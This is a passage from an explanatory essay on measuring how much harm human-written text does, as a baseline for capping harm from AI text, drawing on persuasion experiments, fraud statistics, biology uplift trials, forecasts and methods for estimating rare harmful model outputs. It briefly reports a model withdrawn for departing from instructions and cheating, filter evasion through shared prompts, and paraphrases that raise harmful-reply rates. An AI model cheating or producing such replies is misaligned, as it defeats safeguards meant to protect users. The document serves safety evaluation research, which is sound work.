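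The best evidence that machines can have more effect than human writers comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

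The human experts were debaters who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. All of them had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The AI systems followed a strategy of providing information, which had worked best in earlier research. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes that research, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities that tested 19 models on over 76,000 people. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it than the debaters did.

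| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

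In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

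A ratio cap would not reliably remove this advantage. If the base distribution covered only live chat between people, a 294-word message would be very rare, and a strict cap would mostly prevent it. But language models also learn from essays and articles, where such lengths are normal. A cap on a text's probability also doesn't limit how quickly the text arrives.

Dividing the AI's effect by the human effect gives a rough sense of scale. The ratio is about 1.6 for the elite debaters, 2.7 for the random members of the public and 3.2 for the canvassers who asked for donations. If harm grew in proportion to persuasion, this would be a modest addition to a cap of 10. These ratios aren't estimates of c, because the AI and the people wrote different texts and because the ratios are averages, whereas c has to cover the worst text. A swindler with an AI could also run far more conversations at once,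 and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that scams and disinformation would no longer depend on a limited supply of human workers.

The effects faded substantially. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. Fading offers less protection against fraud, because a victim who later has second thoughts has already lost the money. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

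Some differences make machine text safer. A developer can log a chatbot's conversations to see how often dangerous replies occur and who asks for them, while few private letters leave such a record. The developer can also filter each reply before anyone reads it. A filter that stops nine in ten dangerous replies would cancel the effect of a cap of 10, leaving 2 dangerous replies a day instead of 20 in the earlier example. In the web audit by Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4 Omni missed about a fifth of the pages that experts called toxic. A filter with the same failure rate would let through about four of the 20. People who found a request that got past the filter could also share it with others.

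A developer can even withhold an entire system, which nobody can do with the population of human writers. TVN24 reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often departed from its instructions and tended to cheat. But withdrawing a system after its release doesn't help if a reader has already saved the recipe. And if the developer has published the system's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, it can't recall the system.

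## What evidence could show how much harm human-written text does?

Baseline harm is an average, so measuring it requires deciding what to average over, whose writing to include, how long to wait for the harm, and what to compare it with. These decisions can change the answer by a factor of hundreds.

### Units, writers and comparisons

Suppose a town has 1,000 writers. 999 of them each write 1,000 harmless messages a year, and the other is a swindler who sends a million messages a year and takes $200,000. A message picked at random from the town's two million does about 10 cents of harm on average. If we instead pick a random resident and then one of that resident's messages, the expected harm is 0.02 cents, because we pick the swindler only one time in 1,000. The harm per writer is $200 a year. A designer needs the 10-cent figure if the base distribution is a model trained on all the town's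 messages, and the 0.02-cent figure, which is 500 times smaller, if it is what a random resident would write.

Harm per text also depends on how many people read it. An article with 100,000 readers and a chatbot reply with one reader each count as one text. A designer who estimated harm per text from published articles and applied that figure to chatbot replies would therefore set a limit that is far too loose.

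How long a text takes to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. A swindler can empty a bank account within months, while a virology paper could help someone build a weapon decades after it appeared. Annual statistics suit fraud but would probably miss the harm from the paper.

The harm of a text is the harm that happens with it minus the harm that would have happened without it. This definition is awkward to apply when several texts give the same information. If ten web pages explain a step that a poisoner needs to kill someone, only deleting all ten would prevent the death. Each page then counts as harmless on its own, although the ten together cause a death. Measuring the harm of each page therefore requires a convention, such as assigning each one a tenth of the total.

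The difference can also be negative, as when a warning about a scam saves someone's money. Such texts count as zero in the ratio bound.

### What loss records leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has an unusually large record of fraud. It received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday. Help Net Security reports that total losses rose 26 per cent to $20.877 billion, of which fraud accounts for the $17.7 billion mentioned earlier. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7 per cent, so most of the increase in losses came from the larger number of complaints, which could reflect more crime or more reporting by victims.

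Victims who never report may differ from those who do. Someone who loses $40 may not bother, and someone who loses their savings to a romance scam may be too ashamed. Reported losses understate the total in either case, but the average loss per complaint will be higher than the average loss per victim if mostly small losses go unreported, and lower if mostly large ones do.

The same text can also do very different amounts of harm to different readers. CyberScoop reports that victims aged 60 or over filed 201,000 complaints and lost nearly $7.75 billion. That is about $38,600 per complaint, compared with about $16,300 for all other complaints. Older people may have more savings to lose, or scammers may send them different messages. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

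Assigning a loss to a text is even harder. Suppose a victim receives 400 messages before putting $118,000, the average reported loss for an investment scam, into a fake fund. If we divide the blame equally among the messages, each does $295 of harm. If we blame only the message that gave the account number, the other 399 are harmless. The average is $295 either way, so the choice doesn't affect baseline harm, but it does matter for selection, which can add harm only if some messages are worse than others.

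The records also no longer cover human writing alone. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first in the centre's 25 years to have a section on AI-related scams, which accounted for 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The average loss was about $39,900, close to the average for fraud in general. But victims can report AI use only if they notice it, so the true share may be much larger. A designer who wants a purely human baseline could use records from before chatbots became common, but fraud has changed since then.

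These problems are worse in casualty records, because the databases of attacks and wars discussed earlier list deaths by event, not by text.

### A rough estimate for fraud

Despite these gaps, we can estimate the harm that fraud adds to an average message. The estimate covers messages that Americans receive from other people, wherever the writers live, and uses a one-year horizon.

If all the AI-related scams fall within the fraud total, removing them leaves about $16.8 billion. We then correct for unreported losses and keep only the losses that the text caused, because some victims would have lost the money to another scammer anyway, and phone calls and fake websites also help persuade victims. Finally, we divide by the number of messages that 300 million people receive in a year.

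| | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses, without AI-related scams | $16.8 billion | $16.8 billion | $16.8 billion |
| True losses as a multiple of reported losses | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of the loss caused by the text | 1/4 | 1/2 | all |
| Messages received per person per day | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Harm per message | 0.08 cents | 1.3 cents | 15 cents |

Only the first row comes from the FBI's figures. The next three are assumptions, and they produce a range whose high end is 200 times its low end. Chance adds almost nothing to this uncertainty, because random variation in the number of fraud complaints, about 453,000, would be around 0.15 per cent if victims reported independently. Better data would narrow the range a good deal. Researchers could ask a random sample of people whether they had lost money to fraud and whether they had told the FBI, and phone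 and email companies could count messages.

Even 1.3 cents of harm per reply adds up to a large total over many replies. If people wrote a chatbot's 4 billion daily replies and did 1.3 cents of harm per reply, they would do about $50 million of harm a day. A cap of 10 would allow the chatbot to do ten times as much, or about $500 million a day.

An average over all messages is the wrong baseline for a chatbot, as is a share of web text, because the harm expected from a human-written reply depends on the request. It should be far below 1.3 cents for ordinary questions and far higher for a request to write a letter posing as a bank. The FBI's totals hardly help to estimate the harm of such a letter. The chatbot's reader is the swindler, who loses nothing. The swindler may then send the letter to perhaps 10,000 people, so one reply can do as much harm as thousands of ordinary scam messages.

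### Natural experiments on media and violence

The fraud estimate relied on a guess about how much of the loss would have happened without the text. In a *natural experiment*, one group of people is exposed to a message by accident and a similar group is not, so researchers can compare the two.

Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority, but hills happened to block its signal in some places. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses village-level data to estimate the broadcasts' effects. The method, as described in a 2009 working version (Yanagizawa, 2009), relates radio coverage to the number of prosecutions for genocide violence. Differences in coverage that come from terrain should have little to do with how violent a village already was.

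Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the violence, to the station. The broadcasts increased participation by militias and ordinary civilians. They also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Measuring harm only among people who could hear the station would therefore miss more than half of the militia violence it caused.

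The estimate relies on radio coverage to measure listening and on prosecutions to measure participation in the violence. But a village within range may have had few radios, and the people the courts pursued may not match those who took part. Terrain can also affect violence through roads and trade, not only through radio coverage.

Another objection draws on Scott Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority, a political science site, describes this as plausible and notes that Yanagizawa's method can't disprove it. The method estimates an average effect for villages whose reception depended on the terrain, in a country where militias were already killing people. The same words might have done almost nothing in a peaceful country. A harm function has to average over both kinds of country, and a study of one genocide gives no information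 about the peaceful kind.

RTLM's broadcasts are also only an analogy for text. Yanagizawa models them as a public signal about the value of violence. Listeners know that their neighbours can hear the signal too, and may expect them to join in the violence. A private chatbot reply has no such effect, although a million similar replies might.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2020) examines text that is closer to ordinary writing. It found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees in German municipalities with higher social media use, compared with otherwise similar municipalities. The data covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018). The study also looked at each community's wealth, newspaper sales, number of refugees, support for far-right politics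 and history of hate crime.

This pattern alone wouldn't show that posts cause attacks. A shocking news story could produce both, especially in places where many angry people use Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at major Facebook and internet outages, when people had the same grievances but couldn't read the posts. In the 2019 version of the paper, they report that the outages removed the correlation entirely. Posts unrelated to refugees did not show the effect, and it was weaker when other news distracted people.

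This is good evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence, but weaker evidence about how much harm any particular text did. An outage stops people from arranging to meet as well as from reading hateful posts, and some attackers may wait until it ends. We also can't calculate how many attacks the posts caused from the disappearance of the correlation. Even if we could, we would have to divide that number among the posts, most of which probably led to no attacks.

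Both studies estimate the net effect on violence of everything a channel carried. Any posts that calmed people down would lower this estimate, whereas a harm function would count them as zero, so the estimate can be too low for the ratio bound. However, researchers choose to study RTLM because it was infamous. If a designer took it as typical of human broadcasting, the baseline would be much too high, and the bound would permit far too much harm.

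### Why the fraud method fails for weapons

The method used for fraud gives unreliable estimates when there are almost no events to count. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, or about 0.2 a year over the 25 years since. Dividing that by the middle estimate of 3.3 trillion messages a year gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ deaths per message. If a single attack in that period had killed 100,000 people, the figure would be about 20,000 times higher. One more average fraud complaint would raise the fraud estimate by only about one part in 450,000.

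The weapons figure thus depends almost entirely on whether a very rare event has happened yet. How much a short or empty record can rule out is a separate statistical question. The division would also require the number of deaths that text made possible, and for the anthrax letters, five is only an upper limit. Researchers can still learn something by testing a single step that many people can attempt safely, such as following published instructions in a laboratory.

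### What control groups in uplift trials can do

An *uplift trial* gives some participants an AI system and compares them with a control group that has only the internet. Researchers run such trials to measure what AI adds, but the control group also shows what people can already do with human-made material.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The control group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific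 databases and videos, but not AI tools, which the researchers blocked. They could read forums but not post on them. The other group also had leading AI models from mid-2025 with safety classifiers turned off.

Five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the control group's rate runs from about 2 to 15 per cent. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent when they planned the trial. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers counts this baseline rate among the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed strongly about what novices can do.

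The control group did much better on some steps than others. About 55 per cent kept human cells alive and growing through three rounds, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Many more failed to assemble DNA or produce the virus. Public material can evidently teach a novice some practical skills, but not the whole sequence within eight weeks.

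This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what existing human text enables, but it covers only one step between a text and a catastrophe. The participants were paid and already had a laboratory and materials. Someone planning an attack would have to get a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, then make something far more dangerous and release it. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. For these reasons, 6.6 per cent is too high for a novice acting alone. It could be too low for someone with more time, because participants could not study at home.

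The figure also reflects help from videos, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If participants learned mostly from videos, a system that writes only text might fall short of the same baseline.

The trial also had no group working without the internet, so it lacked the comparison that defines the harm of a text. A group with no access to published methods might have succeeded 1 per cent of the time, in which case public material would account for most of the 6.6 per cent. A trial would need about 240 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Such a trial would be about three times the size of Hong and colleagues', which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR.

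A computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing the effect of a single text. The researchers gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet were right about 5 per cent of the time, and those with AI models were right over 17 per cent of the time. For one virology design task, the researchers gave both groups the published paper it was based on. The internet-only group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, which is not a significant difference.

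The researchers suggest that participants who had the paper no longer needed to find the right literature, only to understand it. If so, the AI's advantage elsewhere came partly from finding texts that people had already written. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of this task and the models sometimes refused to help. Also, no group attempted the task without the paper, so the trial doesn't measure the paper's own effect.

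In the same trial, novices with the internet scored 0.05 on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 0.22 for experts with the internet. A baseline measured on novices is therefore a poor guide to trained readers, who may be the most able to use a dangerous paper. According to METR's post, trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to run, partly because it's harder to recruit experts and to define success at new research.

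The results for AI go out of date quickly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. A 2026 model recommended the right fragments. The control group's result should stay useful for longer, but future control groups will search a web that contains more and more pages written by AI.

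### Asking experts about catastrophes

No trial can measure how often people want to cause a catastrophe, so estimates of the overall risk rely on judgement. In *structured expert judgement*, researchers ask many people the same numerical questions and combine the answers, for instance by taking the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

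Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the risk should now be closer to 1.5 per cent. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters in which the median was again 0.3 per cent. The panels weren't identical, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, so the forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Still, it is hard to put much trust in the 1.5 per cent figure.

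Forecasters in the later survey also predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, which allowed a rare check on their accuracy. The median forecast for the control group was 12 per cent, almost twice the actual rate. Virologists did worst, with a median of 30 per cent, while superforecasters were close at 8 per cent. Perhaps virologists forget how hard their daily work is to learn, although Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single noisy result.

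Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 per cent. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave lower risks than the rest, with a median of 0.18 per cent before the results and 0.10 per cent after. However, a correct prediction about the laboratory is only weak evidence of good judgement about epidemics.

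These figures all cover more than the baseline harm of human writing. They also include accidental laboratory leaks, which may have little to do with dangerous text, and whatever help the forecasters expect from AI in 2028. To isolate the effect of text, we would need to know how far the risk would fall if novices could learn nothing useful from it.

The forecasters' answers to three hypothetical questions allow a crude guess at how much of the outbreak risk depends on the ability of novices. The median forecast of that risk was 0.3 per cent if a future trial found that 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. These points lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2 per cent. On this reading, novices' ability accounts for about 0.1 percentage points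 of the risk, and the rest comes from accidents, experts and governments. If every outbreak killed 100,000 people, those 0.1 percentage points would amount to an average of 100 deaths a year.

This number is even less certain than it looks. The forecasters never considered a success rate of zero, and the calculation leaves out the help that text gives experts. The middle half of the forecasters' original estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The estimate for fraud also spanned a factor of 200, but researchers could narrow it by surveying victims and counting messages. The range for outbreaks covers only how often they happen, and an outbreak in this category could kill far more than 100,000 people. If it killed a billion, the upper estimate for H5N1 that NTI cites, the same 0.1 percentage points would mean a million deaths a year instead of 100.

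## How well can the rarest and worst harms be estimated?

Even a record that contains no catastrophes can be used to set an upper limit on how common they are. If n independent trials produce no events, the *rule of three* gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/n on the event's probability. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If p were higher, more than 95 per cent of such samples would contain at least one event.

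Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffers. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, we can be 95 per cent confident that the reaction affects fewer than one patient in 500. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975. The same article notes that the rule can overestimate how often an unobserved side effect occurs. The limit depends only on the size of the sample, so a reaction that never occurs gets the same limit as one that affects one patient in 5,000 but happened not to occur in the trial.

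### How many harmless texts are enough?

To show that fewer than one in a billion human-written texts is dangerous, a designer would need to check about 3 billion texts and find all of them harmless. At a minute per text, reading them would take 25,000 years of full-time work.

If a sample of a million human texts contains no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the human rate is three in a million. With a ratio cap of 1,000, the designer then couldn't rule out that the system writes dangerous text in three of every 1,000 replies. The earlier example of a chatbot with 4 billion replies a day and a cap of 10 required a human rate below about one in 15 trillion. Demonstrating that would take about 45 trillion harmless texts.

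A classifier could do most of the reading, but it would make mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If a classifier catches only a share d of dangerous texts, finding none in n texts gives a limit of 3/(d·n) instead of 3/n. GPT-4 Omni caught 79 per cent in the audit by Mendu and colleagues. At that rate, a million texts would give a limit of 3.8 in a million, slightly above the 3 in a million for a perfect classifier. But a classifier that catches only one dangerous virology paper in 100 would give a limit of three in 10,000, and multiplying that by a cap of 1,000 would raise it to 30 per cent. If the classifier also wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000, someone has to check 3 million of the 3 billion texts by hand.

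The sample also has to match the request. If one request in a million asks for help with a weapon, a million replies to randomly chosen requests will include about one reply to a weapons request. If that reply is harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies to weapons requests is 95 per cent, because people who helped 95 per cent of the time would still refuse once in 20. The designer would have to collect replies to weapons requests specifically, and few people have written any.

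### Why sample averages usually come out too low

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a harm occurs, but baseline harm also depends on how severe each occurrence is. When severity has a heavy-tailed distribution, it is harder to estimate than frequency.

Suppose that harm follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index α of 1.1. By the share formula given earlier, the worst one in a million cases account for about 28 per cent of the average harm. A sample of a million draws has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these cases, and someone looking only at that sample could not tell that they were missing.

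Most other samples also underestimate the true average. For large samples from a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the chance of an underestimate approaches 1/α, which is 91 per cent here. The median sample of a million gives an average about a quarter too low. The remaining 9 per cent of samples overestimate the true average, sometimes enormously, because they contain an extreme case.

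Larger samples help very slowly. Halving the missing 28 per cent takes about 2,000 times as many draws, or 2 billion. If α were 2, a sample of a million would leave only 0.1 per cent of the average beyond the same level.

A statistician can instead estimate the tail index from the larger cases and calculate the average from the formula, as Cirillo and Taleb did for wars. This uses the data better, but when α is close to 1, a small error in the estimate changes the average greatly. The standard error of the usual estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of cases in the tail. With 400 cases, more than Cirillo and Taleb had, an estimate of 1.1 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.99 to 1.21. At 1.21 the average is about six times the minimum harm, and at 0.99 it is infinite unless harm has a ceiling.

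### Can survivors trust their own record?

The worst outcome, human extinction, cannot appear in any record that people study, because nobody would survive it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of such an event. Their paper deals mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but the argument would apply equally to an engineered pandemic.

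They begin with a single possible catastrophe that happens with probability P and that humanity survives with probability Q. Imagine 200 planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them and leaves survivors on 10. Of the 110 planets that still have inhabitants, only 10, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. Survivors who took 9 per cent as the risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

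(1 − P + P·Q) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this leaves out a piece of evidence, which is that the survivors are there at all. He imagines a planet where a supervolcano erupts before each generation with an unknown probability P, and where life survives each eruption with a known probability Q. Someone in generation n finds k eruptions in the geological record, none of them fatal. The probability of this history is

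(n choose k) · P^k · (1 − P)^(n−k) · Q^k

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n generations. The danger of the eruptions enters only through Q^k, which is the same whatever P is. It therefore cancels when we compare one value of P with another, and the value that fits best is k/n, the observed frequency. Among planets that lasted n generations, the record does tend to understate the eruption rate. But planets with a high rate seldom last that long, and the two effects cancel.

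Thomas illustrates the opposing view with a fisherwoman whose net has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but she learns little or nothing from this about smaller fish, because they would slip through the holes. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks survival is like the second case, because a long history is more likely on a safe planet.

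The disagreement is partly about what people can infer from their own existence. Tegmark and Bostrom, whom Thomas quotes, argue that if observers take billions of years to evolve, they will always find a long, lucky history behind them, however often disasters sterilise other planets. For human writing, Thomas's view seems more reasonable. Nothing guaranteed that people would survive several decades of publishing research on dangerous viruses, and it would be odd to learn nothing from their survival.

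Even so, the record supports only a weak limit. If every eruption is fatal and there have been none, the probability in Thomas's formula becomes (1 − P)^n, which also gives the rule of three. If people have written 100 trillion texts comparable to a chatbot's replies, and none led to extinction, the limit is three in 100 trillion. For a system that writes 4 billion replies a day under a cap of 10, the guarantee would allow an expected 0.4 extinctions in the first year, or a chance of about one in three. Many of the 100 trillion texts are also weak evidence about current risks, since no one writing a letter in 1850 could have explained how to engineer a virus.

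Ćirković and his co-authors suggest ways to reduce the bias in estimates of asteroid risk, such as extrapolating from smaller impacts or comparing the Earth with other bodies in the solar system. A designer could similarly extrapolate from smaller disasters that text contributed to, but has no second population of human writers to compare with ours.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

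Language models allow a better method than waiting for rare events, because a program can calculate the probability that a model would write any given text. Wu and Hilton started this line of work at the Alignment Research Center with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

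The experiments used small models with one, two or four layers, which always output the token with the highest predicted probability. The randomness came from the input, a string of tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each method had to estimate how often such a string would make the model output a particular token. To get reference values, the experiments ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

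Researchers have compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and extrapolates it to values not seen in the sample. One version splits those numbers into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so that 65,536 samples of each give about 4.3 billion combinations.

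Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the rare output. An adversary might know of such inputs when the researchers do not.

### Importance sampling, step by step

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the replies of larger models. They first ran a simpler experiment that shows why single replies are a poor test. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a collection used to test safeguards, without trying to trick the models. A *judge*, a language model trained to score replies, decided which replies were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.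 Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it has only one possible reply to each request.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 replies per request.

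Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get similar estimates from fewer. The method has four steps:

1. Make a *proposal model*, an altered copy of the tested model that writes harmful replies more often but otherwise stays close to the original.
2. Draw k replies from the proposal model and have the judge mark each one.
3. Weight each flagged reply by the probability that the tested model would write it, divided by the probability that the proposal model would.
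4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

If s(x) is the tested model's probability for a reply x, g(x) is the proposal model's, and J(x) is 1 when the judge flags the reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ [s(x) / g(x)] · J(x)

where the sum runs over the k replies. Suppose the tested model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the proposal model writes it half the time. The weight of that reply is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 replies from the proposal model will be harmful, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. Five hundred replies from the tested model itself would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful reply.

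The estimate is correct on average if the proposal model has some chance of writing every harmful reply that the tested model can write. The ideal proposal model would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal the probability being estimated, so a single reply would be enough. But building this model exactly would require knowing that probability in advance, so Angell and colleagues searched a family of altered models for a good approximation.

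The method can fail badly if the proposal model rarely produces one kind of harm. Suppose the tested model also writes a different harmful reply once in 20,000 times, but the proposal model writes it only once in a million. In batches of 500 samples, only about one batch in 2,000 will contain the reply, so nearly every estimate leaves it out. When the reply does appear, its weight of 50 adds 0.1 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times its true rate. The estimates are right on average, but the typical one is too low, as with samples from a heavy-tailed distribution.

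On the StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 replies from the proposal model generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 from the tested model. Across all the tests, including those for flattery and invented facts, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Some of the estimates are far lower, down to about five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Plain sampling cannot check such figures because, by the rule of three, finding no harmful replies in 10,000 shows only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. The comparison also excluded requests for which sampling found no harmful replies. The method is therefore well supported for moderately rare replies, but there is little direct evidence that it works for the extremely rare ones that matter most for a ratio bound.

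Small changes in the wording of a request can also change the rate of harmful replies enormously. The team had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent for the worst paraphrase. A designer who measured p(U) for one wording would therefore have learned little about its value for another.

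Angell and colleagues found that estimates for 30 per cent of the paraphrases were good predictors of the highest rates among the other 70 per cent. However, they divided the paraphrases at random, so almost every question had paraphrases in both groups. Predicting the worst case for new questions would be harder.

### Waiting times and guaranteed bounds

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If the replies are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first 105,000 are all safe. The number of replies before the first unsafe one is still meaningful when the replies aren't independent, such as when an attacker revises the prompt after every refusal.

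The researchers treat the problem like a medical trial in which some patients are still alive at the end. If sampling stops after 500 safe replies, they know only that the waiting time for an unsafe reply is longer than 500. They train a program to predict waiting times from prompts, then adjust its predictions using a separate set of prompts. The adjustment is meant to make the true waiting time at least as long as predicted for about 90 per cent of new prompts. They also use the method to allocate a limited number of replies among the prompts used for this adjustment.

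In their main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions of sentences from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. The optimised method came close to the 90 per cent target. But it never predicted as many as 2,400 safe replies, because the team capped its predictions below that number to keep the guarantee close to the target. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so the predictions may be wrong for one prompt in ten, and those could be the most dangerous ones. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the ones used for the adjustment.

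*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt is harmful. The bound is certain if the judge's verdicts are taken as correct. All possible replies form a tree that branches at each token, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance that the model takes it. If the beginning of a reply is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The method follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. This total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses most of the harmful replies.

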